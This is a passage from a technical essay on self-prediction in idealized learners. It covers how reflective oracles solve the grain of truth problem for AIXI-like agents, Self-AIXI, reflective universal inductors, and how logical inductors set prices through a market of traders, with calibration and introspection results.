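Solomonoff's predictor narrowly avoids this problem. His hypotheses include programs that may stop producing output, and a program can approximate their probabilities from below. A program can also approximate the average over all of them from below, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. But AIXI also has to choose actions, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that no program can approximate the resulting agent from below. A world containing two AIXI agents is therefore not among either agent's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues report the same problem in joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter proposed in 2025 and which predicts its own actions together with its observations. Joint AIXI's hypotheses don't include its own behaviour, and it fails to learn certain adversarial sequences.

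Meulemans and colleagues explain why, with two players, adding the missing agent does not repair the list. If we add player 1's strategy to player 2's hypotheses, player 2's beliefs change, and its best strategy may change too. We then have to add the new strategy to player 1's hypotheses, which may change player 1's best strategy, and so on without end. The list has to be a fixed point that already contains the agents that reason with it. Finding a large list of this kind is the grain of truth problem.

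The problem comes from game theory. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other and end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that each knows its own payoffs, sees every move and has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. This last condition can be weakened so that each player only has to give positive probability to every event that actually has positive probability.

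*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* illustrates the condition with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One set of strategies contains "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for each t, plus the version with no round limit, which defects only after the other player does. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best reply is also in the set. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

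Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that larger classes face a general obstacle. As Wyeth and colleagues state his result, for games such as matching pennies no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- players learn to predict each other;
- the class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions;
- for every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised one gives more than some minimum probability;
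- every player always has a nearly best reply within the class.

By their count, 22 years passed between Kalai and Lehrer's paper and the first rich class with a grain of truth.

### How the oracle puts the agent on the list

The solution uses every oracle machine as a hypothesis. Each machine receives a history and outputs the next symbol. If a machine may never answer, the oracle supplies an output for it, so a list of programs is also a list of hypotheses. Without an oracle, no program could list exactly the programs that always answer.

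The weighted average over this list must itself be an oracle machine. The halving search measures each hypothesis's probabilities, so averaging them is straightforward if the weights add up to 1. Solomonoff's weights add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. This complicates Bayes' rule, because updating the weights requires dividing by the probability the predictor gave to the history so far. Wyeth and colleagues therefore build a machine, Q, that obtains a copy of its own text and queries the oracle for Q's predictions on shorter histories. Q never runs itself, so there is no infinite regress. The resulting predictor is one of its own hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives.

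An oracle machine must also be able to compute the agent's choices. Later rewards count for less, so the agent can ignore the distant future and estimate the value of each action to any precision. Estimates can't show that two actions are exactly tied, so the agent compares them with a single oracle query, like the matching pennies players described earlier. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stated without proof in 2015 that optimal agents could work this way. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved it in 2016. The best agent for any prior of this kind is then an oracle machine, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself.

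This class escapes Nachbar's theorem because it contains a contrarian strategy. In round t, this strategy asks the oracle about the tth machine on the list, with threshold 1/2, and does the opposite of the answer. If that machine is deterministic, the contrarian is certain to act differently from it in round t. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one at some point takes an action the contrarian would never take. Nachbar's condition about deterministic counterparts therefore fails, and the other three can all hold at once.

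Foster and Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. Suppose we add a tiny random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff in matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same value, which now has probability zero. But players who do not randomise either fail to predict each other or pass up a chance to win. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their countable class cannot include arbitrary real numbers. They add that every player's beliefs give some weight to machines that may never halt, and the oracle determines how to complete them. It can therefore adjust the beliefs so that the two actions have exactly equal value, which experience alone would not achieve.

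A reflective oracle also resolves the objection from the critic in the online exchange, who had argued that an agent does far more computation than any one of its hypotheses could reproduce. A hypothesis can get the result of all that computation by querying the oracle, and each query counts as a single step. One of the agent's hypotheses can therefore model the agent itself, but this works because the oracle's own computation isn't counted, so the construction doesn't resolve the objection for agents without an oracle.

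### What converges, and for whom

Once an agent has a grain of truth, the usual convergence theorem applies, so the agent's estimate of the reward it will get from the policy it is following approaches the true value. (A policy is a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's actions after each history.) Wyeth and colleagues show that in a repeated game that the players know, Bayesian players who use the predictor Q to model each other satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. They say that the 2016 paper suggested this result without proving it or constructing the necessary class of strategies, and wrongly claimed that players must know that the others are Bayesian.

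If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example with matching pennies. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the time, while player 2 always plays heads and wins the remaining third. Either could win every round by changing its play. But each has a dogmatic prior, which gives a very high probability to never receiving reward again if it ever departs from its current policy. Neither tests this belief, so neither corrects it, even though both predict what actually happens to them with growing accuracy.

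Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, gets around the problem by making the agent explore. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, acts as if that environment were the true one until most of the discounted reward has arrived, and then draws again. Sometimes it will draw an environment in which a different policy would earn more reward, and it will then try that policy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that if all players do this, then for any margin ε the probability that a given player is within ε of its best reply tends to 1. The players need not know the game, or even that other players exist, because each can learn about the others as parts of its environment. Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior weights to add up to exactly 1, since otherwise the draw might select nothing.

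These results do not establish which equilibrium the players reach. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma need not end up cooperating, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

The need to explore does not count against the learning claim, because a single agent in an ordinary environment can also have a dogmatic prior and may never discover its mistake if it doesn't explore.

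### Self-AIXI, an agent that has to learn its own policy

In these results, an agent learns about other agents of its own kind. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is also uncertain about its own policy. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own behavior. For each possible action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it took that action now and afterwards behaved as it predicts it will, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This self-prediction replaces ordinary AIXI's search through all future courses of action.

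Self-prediction is of practical interest to engineers because planning by search takes a lot of computation, and some learning systems already train a model of their own choices to narrow the search. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing what strategy they will eventually follow. Self-AIXI resembles Daniel's proposal that a planner should learn its own behaviour as one more regularity in the world.

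Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about itself by the same rule it uses for its other beliefs. If it initially gives equal weight to "I always turn left" and "I turn left half the time", then after ten left turns it favours the first by 1,024 to 1. But its self-predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if its true policy is among the hypotheses. That policy depends on the self-predictions, which depend on the list of hypotheses. Catt and colleagues assumed that a suitable list existed and did not construct one.

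Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class of oracle-computable policies that contains both the predictor Self-AIXI needs for its self-model and the policy that results from using that predictor. They proved this for environments whose probabilities a program can compute to any precision, and also for environments that use the same oracle as the agent. The second result is more useful because no program can list all the environments of the first kind. Meulemans and colleagues independently reached a similar result.

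When Self-AIXI's true policy is on the list, its predictions of its actual behaviour converge to the truth. Catt and colleagues also hoped its actions would converge to AIXI's, which requires a further condition. Roughly, the later behaviour that the agent predicts for itself must not fall much further short of the best possible after an unusual action. They conjectured that all reasonable classes satisfy this condition, but Meulemans and colleagues proved that it can fail for Solomonoff's prior. They considered planners that search a fixed number of steps ahead before relying on their self-model, including Self-AIXI, which searches one step. For any such planner, they constructed a computable environment and a version of the prior with which the planner never learns to act as well as its own beliefs about the environment would allow.

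For example, suppose an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.5 per step, or go through a door into a room where pressing a button yields 1 per step and doing anything else yields 0. Its self-model gives a 99% chance that it would never press the button, so going through the door looks almost worthless and it stays at home. The self-model is wrong, because in the room the agent would compare the two actions and press the button at once. But the agent never enters the room, and its correct predictions about staying at home give it no reason to revise its belief about what it would do there, so that belief can stay wrong forever. A planner that searched two steps ahead would consider going through the door and then pressing the button, and would choose to do so.

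### A predictor whose oracle answers only about its own predictions

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it never treats its own actions as evidence about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that have a single set of hypotheses about both. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, generates the agent's actions and observations together as one string of bits, so the agent can learn about others from its own behaviour. A universe in which two agents run the same code has a shorter description than one in which they run unrelated code, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives more weight to universes where agents are similar. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent, whichever programming language we use to measure length. The agents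 also use this link when they choose actions.

Such an agent must have a grain of truth about a universe that contains it. Reflective oracles can provide one, but Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its hypotheses are machines M that write one bit at a time and may consult an oracle. If λ_M(h) is the probability that M's output begins with the string h, and w_M is its prior weight, the predictor is the average

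ρ(h) = Σ w_M λ_M(h),

taken over all such machines. Its probability that the next bit is b after history h is ρ(hb)/ρ(h). A query to the oracle consists of a bit b, a rational number p and a history h, and asks whether this probability is greater than p. The oracle answers by the same rule as a reflective oracle, and so may randomise when the probability equals p. The definition is again circular, because ρ averages over machines that consult the oracle.

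Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable oracle exists for any prior if the prior gives positive weight to all the machines and a program can approximate it from below. Their convergence theorem applies to any universe that one of the machines generates, including universes that contain agents using ρ. With probability 1, the largest difference between ρ's probability for any future event and the true probability shrinks to zero.

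The existence proof requires a limit on oracle calls. Before writing each bit, a machine must compute a number N without consulting the oracle, and may then make at most N queries. Estimating a probability to a given precision takes a bounded number of queries, but finding the exact value of an action may take infinitely many. An agent with this oracle therefore cannot plan over an infinite future. It can plan k steps ahead and accept actions whose value is within a small error of the best. If k grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero over time, the agent still belongs to its own class and avoids the failure that affects planners with a fixed k.

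| | Reflective oracle | Oracle of the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query concerns | The output of any oracle machine | The predictor's own next prediction |
| Machines that may never answer | The oracle assigns the missing probability to possible outputs | The missing probability stays out of the average |
| Priors | Agents with different priors can share an oracle | All agents must use the same prior |
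| Calls to the oracle | No limit | A limit set before each bit |
| Planning | Can cover an infinite future | Covers a finite number of steps, which can grow |
| Uniqueness | Many reflective oracles exist | Open question |

The new oracle is closer to ordinary machine learning, where a system can consult a trained predictor but has no general way to ask about arbitrary programs. However, requiring a single prior is a serious drawback for modeling agents that start with different opinions.

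On uniqueness, Meulemans and colleagues say only that several inductors might be compatible with the same prior. A lopsided prior makes this seem likely. Suppose 90% of the weight belongs to a machine that queries the oracle on whether the next bit is more likely to be 1, then outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. If the oracle answers yes to the first such query, the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least 90%, which makes yes correct. If it answers no, the probability is at most 10%, which makes no correct. A proof would still have to show that both answers extend to a complete oracle.

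### How much of this is learning

A universe that contradicts its predictor shows what the learner does and what the oracle does. Before each bit, a machine K queries the oracle on whether the reflective universal inductor gives 1 a probability above 1/2. K outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose that K generates the actual universe and currently has a weight of 0.2. The other hypotheses do not consult the oracle, and together they give 1 a probability of 90%. If x is K's probability of outputting 1, the predictor's probability for 1 is 0.2x + 0.72. This is above 1/2 for every possible x, so the oracle answers yes and K outputs 0. The predictor therefore gave the wrong bit a probability of 72%, and Bayes' rule raises K's weight from 0.2 to about 0.71. The learner corrects its error with the same update it would apply to any other hypothesis.

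Suppose that the other hypotheses give the next bit an 80% probability of being 1. The predictor's probability is then about 0.71x + 0.23, where x is the probability that K outputs 1. If x were 0, the prediction would be below 1/2 and K would output 1, while if x were 1, the prediction would be above 1/2 and K would output 0. Only a prediction of exactly 1/2 is consistent, which requires x to be about 0.38, so the oracle must answer yes about 62% of the time. As K's weight approaches 1, x approaches 1/2 and the prediction becomes accurate. The learner discovers from its errors that it is facing K, but the oracle has to supply the value of x before the bit appears, and reweighting hypotheses does not produce that value.

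In this example the predictor could solve for x on its own, because there is only one unknown. In the full class, infinitely many machines query the oracle about each other's effects on the prediction, and the existence theorem guarantees a solution to all the equations at once. So these agents are an extreme form of the borderline case mentioned at the start, a predictor that solves for a fixed point at every step.

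Reflective oracles work because their answers about machines that use them are consistent, a property that self-reference makes hard to obtain. Extra computing power alone would not have been enough. If we gave every hypothesis an oracle for the halting problem, the argument about contrarian sequences would apply again one level up, and the predictor would still be missing from its own list of hypotheses. A defender of the learning claim could reply that the oracle is just one more idealisation, since Solomonoff induction already assumes unlimited computing power, but that reply does not account for this consistency.

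The results do support a conditional version of the learning claim. If a predictor's hypotheses already include the predictor, it can learn about itself without a new rule, with the usual error of log₂(1/w). This is not trivial, because a learner's predictions about itself might have kept changing what it was trying to predict, even after it had the right hypothesis.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle, though they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They consider it more reasonable for an agent that predicts only itself, because its models of itself and its environment can naturally use the same oracle. The environment does not have to consult the oracle, as long as the environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent made entirely of ordinary programs has no such oracle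 and would have to compute approximate fixed points itself.

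## How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

A logical inductor's probabilities are the prices in an imaginary market where programs bet on mathematical sentences. Each day, it sets these prices by searching for an approximate fixed point. An ordinary program can carry out every step given enough time, so logical induction needs no oracle.

### A market in mathematical sentences

A theorem prover derives consequences from some axioms and releases its results day by day. Let D_n be the finite set of sentences released by day n. For example, the axioms might be those of Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, and D_n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues call any growing list of this kind a deductive process if a program can generate it.

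Each day the reasoner writes down its probabilities, giving all but finitely many sentences a probability of 0. Writing them down separates what it already believes from what it could work out with more time. The probability of a sentence is also the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at these prices.

We value shares in unsettled sentences using worlds, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it labels everything in D_n true and follows the rules for words such as "and", "or" and "not". This condition is weaker than logical consistency. A plausible world can label both "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd" true until the prover has released enough sentences to connect the two. Its advantage is that a program can check it for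 any finite set of sentences by going through the possible truth values. As the prover releases more theorems, fewer worlds remain plausible.

The algorithm starts with no information about what the sentences mean. If we number the basic sentences, it receives only messages such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", which don't show whether a sentence is about prime numbers, computer programs or the algorithm's own prices.

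### When a trader exploits the reasoner

A trader is a program that takes the day number n and writes down a strategy for that day. The strategy is a list of formulas that give the number of shares to buy in each sentence, with negative numbers for sales. The formulas can combine prices from that day and all earlier days using addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a safe form of division. The resulting formulas are all continuous, so a small change in prices never causes a jump in the trade. A trader is efficiently computable if it writes down its strategy in time polynomial in n.

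Traders need no mathematical knowledge to profit from a pricing mistake. One strategy compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ". If the prices differ by d dollars, it buys d shares of the cheaper sentence and sells d shares of the more expensive one. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payouts cancel out and the trader keeps d² dollars, or 1 cent if the prices differ by 10 cents.

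A trader's worth in a given world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, stays above some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the prover releases the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50. Its shares are worthless in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false, so its lowest plausible worth is −$4.50. From day 10, the sentence is true in all plausible worlds. The trader's ten shares cost $5 and are now worth $10, so its worth is $5 and rises by 50 cents a day.

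The profit does not have to be certain. Suppose the price of a sentence falls towards zero even though the axioms do not refute it. A trader can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. Some plausible world always makes the sentence true, so the trader's highest plausible worth grows without limit. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner must keep the price of such a sentence from falling to zero.

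The lower limit on worth excludes traders who profit only by taking ever larger risks. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. If the money at risk in each batch exceeds the trader's earnings so far by a growing margin, its worth has no lower limit, so it does not exploit the reasoner.

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner. As Garrabrant and colleagues write it in slides from August 2016, if a trader's lowest plausible worth is bounded below, its highest plausible worth must be bounded above. Any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

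The logical induction criterion relaxes an older standard of rationality. Ramsey and de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Eells objected in 1990 that this demands too much, because a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing a logical fact that the other person does not. The logical induction criterion lets traders profit from the reasoner's ignorance, as long as no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The criterion does not mention self-reference. Garrabrant and colleagues say they designed logical inductors only to be computable and hard to exploit, and that ten other desirable properties of reasoning follow from that.

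### Prices at which a trader cannot gain

Suppose for now that there is only one trader and that the reasoner can read its strategy before posting prices. A subroutine called MarketMaker then searches for prices at which the trader gains almost nothing in any world.

Suppose the trader buys 10 × (0.8 − p) shares of a sentence when its price is p. At a price of 0.7, it buys one share and gains 30 cents if the sentence is true. At 0.9, it sells one share and gains 90 cents if the sentence is false. At 0.8, it does not trade, so it gains nothing whether the sentence is true or false. MarketMaker can therefore neutralise this trader by setting the price at 0.8, even if 0.8 is not a sensible probability for the sentence.

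Suppose a trader buys one share at any price below 0.8 and sells one share at any price of 0.8 or more. No price can prevent this trader from making a gain in some world. If the price is below 0.8, it gains more than 20 cents in worlds where the sentence is true. If the price is 0.8 or more, it gains at least 80 cents in worlds where the sentence is false.

This abrupt trader might bet on the wrong side of an ordinary sentence, but it would always win on a sentence that amounts to "today's price of this sentence is below 0.8", because a price below 0.8 makes the sentence true and any other price makes it false. By betting on a new sentence of this kind each time the last bet was settled, it could exploit any reasoner. No reasoner could meet the criterion if such traders were allowed, so the rules exclude them by requiring strategies to be continuous. A continuous trader may change its bet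 very steeply around 0.8, but a small enough change in price will always change its bet only slightly.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention another way to achieve this, which is to let a strategy accept a range of trades at the same price. The abrupt trader would then be acceptable if, at exactly 0.8, it would accept any trade between buying one share and selling one. That range includes not trading, so a price of 0.8 would neutralise the trader. Reflective oracles use the same method when they allow any answer at the threshold.

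When a strategy involves many sentences, the trade in one may depend on the prices of others, so MarketMaker has to find all the prices together. The proof that suitable prices exist uses a price-adjustment map. Let V(φ) be a candidate price for φ, and let T(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at the candidate prices. The map replaces V(φ) with

max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))).

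In other words, it adds the number of shares to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Adding shares to a price makes no economic sense, but it gives the fixed points a useful property. If the map leaves every price unchanged, then for each sentence one of the following must be true:

- the trader does not trade the sentence;
- the trader buys it, and its price is exactly 1;
- the trader sells it, and its price is exactly 0.

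A share is always worth between $0 and $1, so a trader cannot profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0. At a fixed point, the trader's trade as a whole therefore makes no profit in any world.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the map has a fixed point. The strategy involves only finitely many sentences, so the candidate prices form a cube with one dimension for each sentence. The map sends this cube into itself, and it is continuous because the trades depend continuously on the prices.

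For the trader that buys 10 × (0.8 − p) shares, the map sends p to 8 − 9p, cut off at 0 and 1, and its only fixed point is 0.8. Applying the map repeatedly from 0.7 never reaches 0.8, because the price goes to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. MarketMaker instead goes through all finite lists of rational prices and stops at the first one where the trader's gain on day n is at most 2^−n dollars in every world. In this example, a price of 0.79 would let the trader gain up to 2.1 cents, which is within the limit on day 5 (about 3.1 cents) but not on day 6 (about 1.6 cents). Since the daily limits 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to $1, the trader's worth never exceeds $1 in any world.

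### Combining all the traders into one

The criterion covers infinitely many traders, but MarketMaker can handle only one. So the rest of the algorithm combines them all into a single trader that exploits the reasoner if any of them does.

First, a subroutine called Budgeter limits each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars. If a trader has already lost b dollars in some plausible world, Budgeter cancels all its later trades. Otherwise, it scales down the day's trade just enough to keep the trader within its budget in every plausible world. For example, if the trader has $2 left in one such world and today's trade would lose $8 there, Budgeter cuts the trade to at most a quarter of its size. By definition, a trader that exploits the reasoner has limited losses, so some budget is large enough never to restrict it.

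Next, TradingFirm adds the traders together. It lists all the efficiently computable ones by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and running each program only up to its limit. A program that has not produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, in separate copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. TradingFirm multiplies the trades of the copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b) and adds up the results. The firm's total possible loss is finite because the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b is 2.

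On day n, the whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Budgeter works out how much each copy can still afford to lose in the worlds that D_n leaves plausible.
2. TradingFirm combines the copies' trades into one strategy.
3. MarketMaker searches for prices at which this strategy gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world.
4. The reasoner adopts these prices as its probabilities for the day.

The proof that this works is by contradiction. If an efficient trader exploited the reasoner, one of that trader's copies would too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on all the other copies combined, so it would also exploit the reasoner. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's worth below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner.

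The same argument limits what each copy can gain. If a copy's worth is B, the firm's worth is at least 2^−(k+b) × B − 2, and it never exceeds 1, so B is at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. At a budget of $4, this limit is $384 for the third trader and about 6 × 10^31 dollars for the hundredth, so the guarantee offers little protection against traders far down the list.

### How the prices learn

MarketMaker searches for prices that are safe in all worlds, including those the theorem prover has already ruled out, and never uses D_n. The prover's results affect the prices through Budgeter, which reduces the influence of traders that have lost money.

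In a simple example, two traders have equal weight and budgets of $1 each. They bet on one new sentence a day, and the prover confirms each sentence before the next day. At price p, the optimist buys 10 × (0.8 − p) shares and the pessimist buys 10 × (0.6 − p). Together they buy 14 − 20p shares, so MarketMaker sets the price at 0.7, where this total is zero. The optimist then buys one share and the pessimist sells one. The reasoner passes the share between them, and because the sentence is true, the pessimist loses 30 cents to the optimist. After three days, the pessimist has only 10 cents left. Budgeter therefore shrinks the pessimist's next trade, which moves the price to about 0.76. That trade uses up the pessimist's budget, and from the fifth day on, the price is 0.8. A third trader that bought at every price below 1 would push the price higher.

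The traders' budgets play much the same role as the weights of hypotheses in a Bayesian predictor. But a Bayesian hypothesis has to predict every observation, whereas a trader only has to find one kind of mistake in the current prices. The trader that compares φ with "not not φ", for example, doesn't need to estimate whether either sentence is true. The algorithm also has no direct rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way it updates its beliefs "is not very transparent".

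Even so, the criterion alone implies that a logical inductor learns. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this for all inputs at once, and the program takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. For each n, let φ_n state that the program's output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. Running the program on input n proves φ_n, but finding the first proof might take a day, the second 10 days and the third 100. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of φ_n on day n nevertheless tends to 1. The same holds for any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, which covers the earlier result about programs that all halt.

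In outline, the proof describes a trader that would exploit the reasoner if the price did not tend to 1. Suppose the price of φ_n on day n falls below 0.9 infinitely often. The trader buys φ_n when its price is below 0.95, and buys more at lower prices, up to its full amount at 0.9. It never holds more than one share in total of sentences that it hasn't yet seen settled, so it never risks more than $1. Every φ_n is a theorem, so each share is eventually worth $1, for a profit of at least 5 cents. The trader can then buy again the next time the price is low. Since this happens infinitely often, its profits have no limit, and it exploits the reasoner.

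The trader has to work out which of its bets the prover has settled, which may take longer than its time limit allows. So each day it spends only a limited number of steps on checking, and it treats a bet as open until a check has finished. It may wait a very long time between purchases, but the proof requires only that each wait end. The trader only has to write φ_n down, not find a proof of it, so the prices can be accurate arbitrarily long before the prover reaches a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

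### Is the fixed-point search machinery for self-reference?

The logical induction algorithm solves for a fixed point at every step, which makes it a borderline case for the claim that self-reference reduces to approximate learning. Whether it supports the claim depends on the purpose of the search for a fixed point.

On one reading, the search for prices is part of a general method of prediction. Traders react to the current prices whatever the sentences are about, so prices and trades depend on each other even in a market on the digits of π. MarketMaker would still have to do the same search if we removed every sentence that mentions the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the method also applies outside logic, since the basic sentences could stand for the bits of a webcam image. They describe their results as an extension of work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012),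 who built a learning algorithm from a similar betting market on events. An older method, defensive forecasting, also chooses each forecast so that a continuous betting strategy cannot profit from it, and it is usually applied to ordinary sequences of events.

Moreover, MarketMaker does not solve the problem of self-reference, which is to find an announcement that stays correct once the world has reacted to it. MarketMaker's map includes the traders' reaction but not the world's. In the earlier example, "today's price of this sentence is below 0.8", suppose that the traders with most of the money value the sentence at 0.3, as if it were an ordinary claim. MarketMaker then sets a price near 0.3, which makes the sentence true. Traders who bought it gain money from those who sold it, and the next sentence of this kind starts at a higher price. The reasoner thus has to learn from its losses how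 the truth of such sentences depends on its prices, which a reflective oracle never has to do.

On the opposite reading, the algorithm handles self-reference by design. In ordinary methods for combining expert advice, the experts state their predictions before seeing the combined forecast, so there is no circularity. In logical induction, traders respond to the prices that the reasoner is about to adopt, and the reasoner calculates their response in advance. This is a kind of self-prediction, because the traders' strategies are part of the reasoner's algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues connect the circularity between prices and trades with the classic paradoxes, and they attribute the inductor's success with paradoxical sentences to the continuity requirement. They suspect that continuity is a general way for limited reasoners to avoid such paradoxes.

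The search also finds a suitable price in cases where correction after the fact might not. Once traders have learned that the sentence is true at prices below 0.8 and false otherwise, they buy below 0.8 and sell above it, each with its own steep but continuous reaction, so the reasoner needs a price very close to 0.8. If it only adjusted yesterday's price in the direction of yesterday's trades, it could swing back and forth like the price-adjustment map, which alternated between 0 and 1. A logical inductor computes its own fixed points by search rather than learning, while Bayesian predictors with a reflective oracle leave this step to the oracle.

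The first reading fits the algorithm better. The learning claim requires that no machinery be made specially for self-reference, and MarketMaker treats a sentence about its own prices the same way as one about π. It is a general method, even though it is useful against paradoxes. But the learning claim also requires the beliefs to come from ordinary error correction, and the algorithm only partly meets this requirement. Correction determines which traders have money to bet with, while a separate search, which keeps no record of its earlier attempts, turns their bets into prices. Anyone who expects a predictor to learn about itself just by adjusting to past mistakes would have to show that it can do without this search.

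## Calibration and a logical inductor's beliefs about its current beliefs

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she announces an 80% chance of rain. The rule that no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices gives those prices a version of this property. It also implies that the inductor learns its own prices, even when a sentence contradicts the price it receives.

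### How often the 80% claims are true

Let φ_1, φ_2 and so on be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute, and suppose that a logical inductor's price for φ_n on day n is between 0.79 and 0.81 for infinitely many n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the fraction of true sentences among those priced in this range approaches a limit, the limit is also between 0.79 and 0.81. If the fraction never approaches a limit, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value in that range infinitely often. Sentences priced just inside the range count only partially toward the fraction, because traders' formulas must be continuous. For example, if a sentence's weight rises from 0 to 1 as its price goes from 0.79 to 0.791, a sentence priced at 0.7905 counts as half a sentence.

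The fraction of true sentences can fail to settle even when every price is reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. All the sentences in a cluster state that the same digit of π is even, and that digit is too far out for the reasoner to calculate in time, so 50% is a reasonable price for every sentence. But each cluster contains just over 90% of all the sentences up to its end, so the fraction of true sentences is above 90% after a true cluster and below 10% after a false one. It is near 50% only briefly, as it moves between these extremes.

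Calibration is also easy to fake. A reasoner that is sure of some sentences can assign them 80% probability to make up for too many falsehoods among its other 80% claims. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes a more extreme trick for a forecaster who only wants her average forecast to match the overall frequency. She announces 1 whenever the outcomes so far add up to more than her forecasts, and 0 whenever they add up to less. Her forecasts are worthless, but the two totals never differ by more than 1, whatever the outcomes.

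Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that the prices are unbiased on any selection of sentences that a trader could make. A selection gives each sentence a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. They may depend continuously on the prices, so "sentences priced above 50%" is a permissible selection if its edge is soft. Let t_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. The bias up to day n is the weighted average

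Σ w_i (P_i(φ_i) − t_i) / Σ w_i,

where P_i(φ_i) is the price of φ_i on day i and both sums run from 1 to n. The theorem states that the bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and that if it converges, it converges to zero. For the clusters, the bias can still be large on most days.

A stronger theorem guarantees that the bias converges to zero, but it needs good feedback. The selected days must be far enough apart that, before the next one arrives, a program can find out whether the current day's sentence was true. The selected days must all come from a list f(1), f(2), and so on. A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), and to settle the sentence for day f(n) in time proportional to f(n+1).

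A betting strategy that Vovk and colleagues use shows why feedback helps. Suppose the price is always 50 cents but 70% of the sentences are true. A bettor with K dollars buys 0.1 × K shares each time, so she risks 5% of her money. Her capital grows by about 1.9% per bet on average, which multiplies it by more than 100 million over 1,000 bets. But to choose the size of each bet, she has to know how much money she has, which she can't know until her earlier bets have been settled. In the cluster example, a bettor without feedback may hold a billion open bets on a single digit of π.

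### Beliefs about today's prices

A program computes the inductor's prices, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. Let ψ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7". The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues states that the inductor learns to price ψ_n correctly on day n, except when the price of φ_n is close to 0.6 or 0.7.

The exception takes the form of a margin δ_n, which can be any efficiently computable sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero. For every such sequence there is a sequence of errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

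- if the price of φ_n is between 0.6 + δ_n and 0.7 − δ_n, the price of ψ_n is above 1 − ε_n;
- if the price of φ_n is not between 0.6 − δ_n and 0.7 + δ_n, the price of ψ_n is below ε_n.

With a margin of 0.01, the first rule applies to a price of 0.65 and the second to a price of 0.75. Neither applies to 0.605, so the theorem allows any price for ψ_n. The ends of the interval may change from day to day and depend on the prices.

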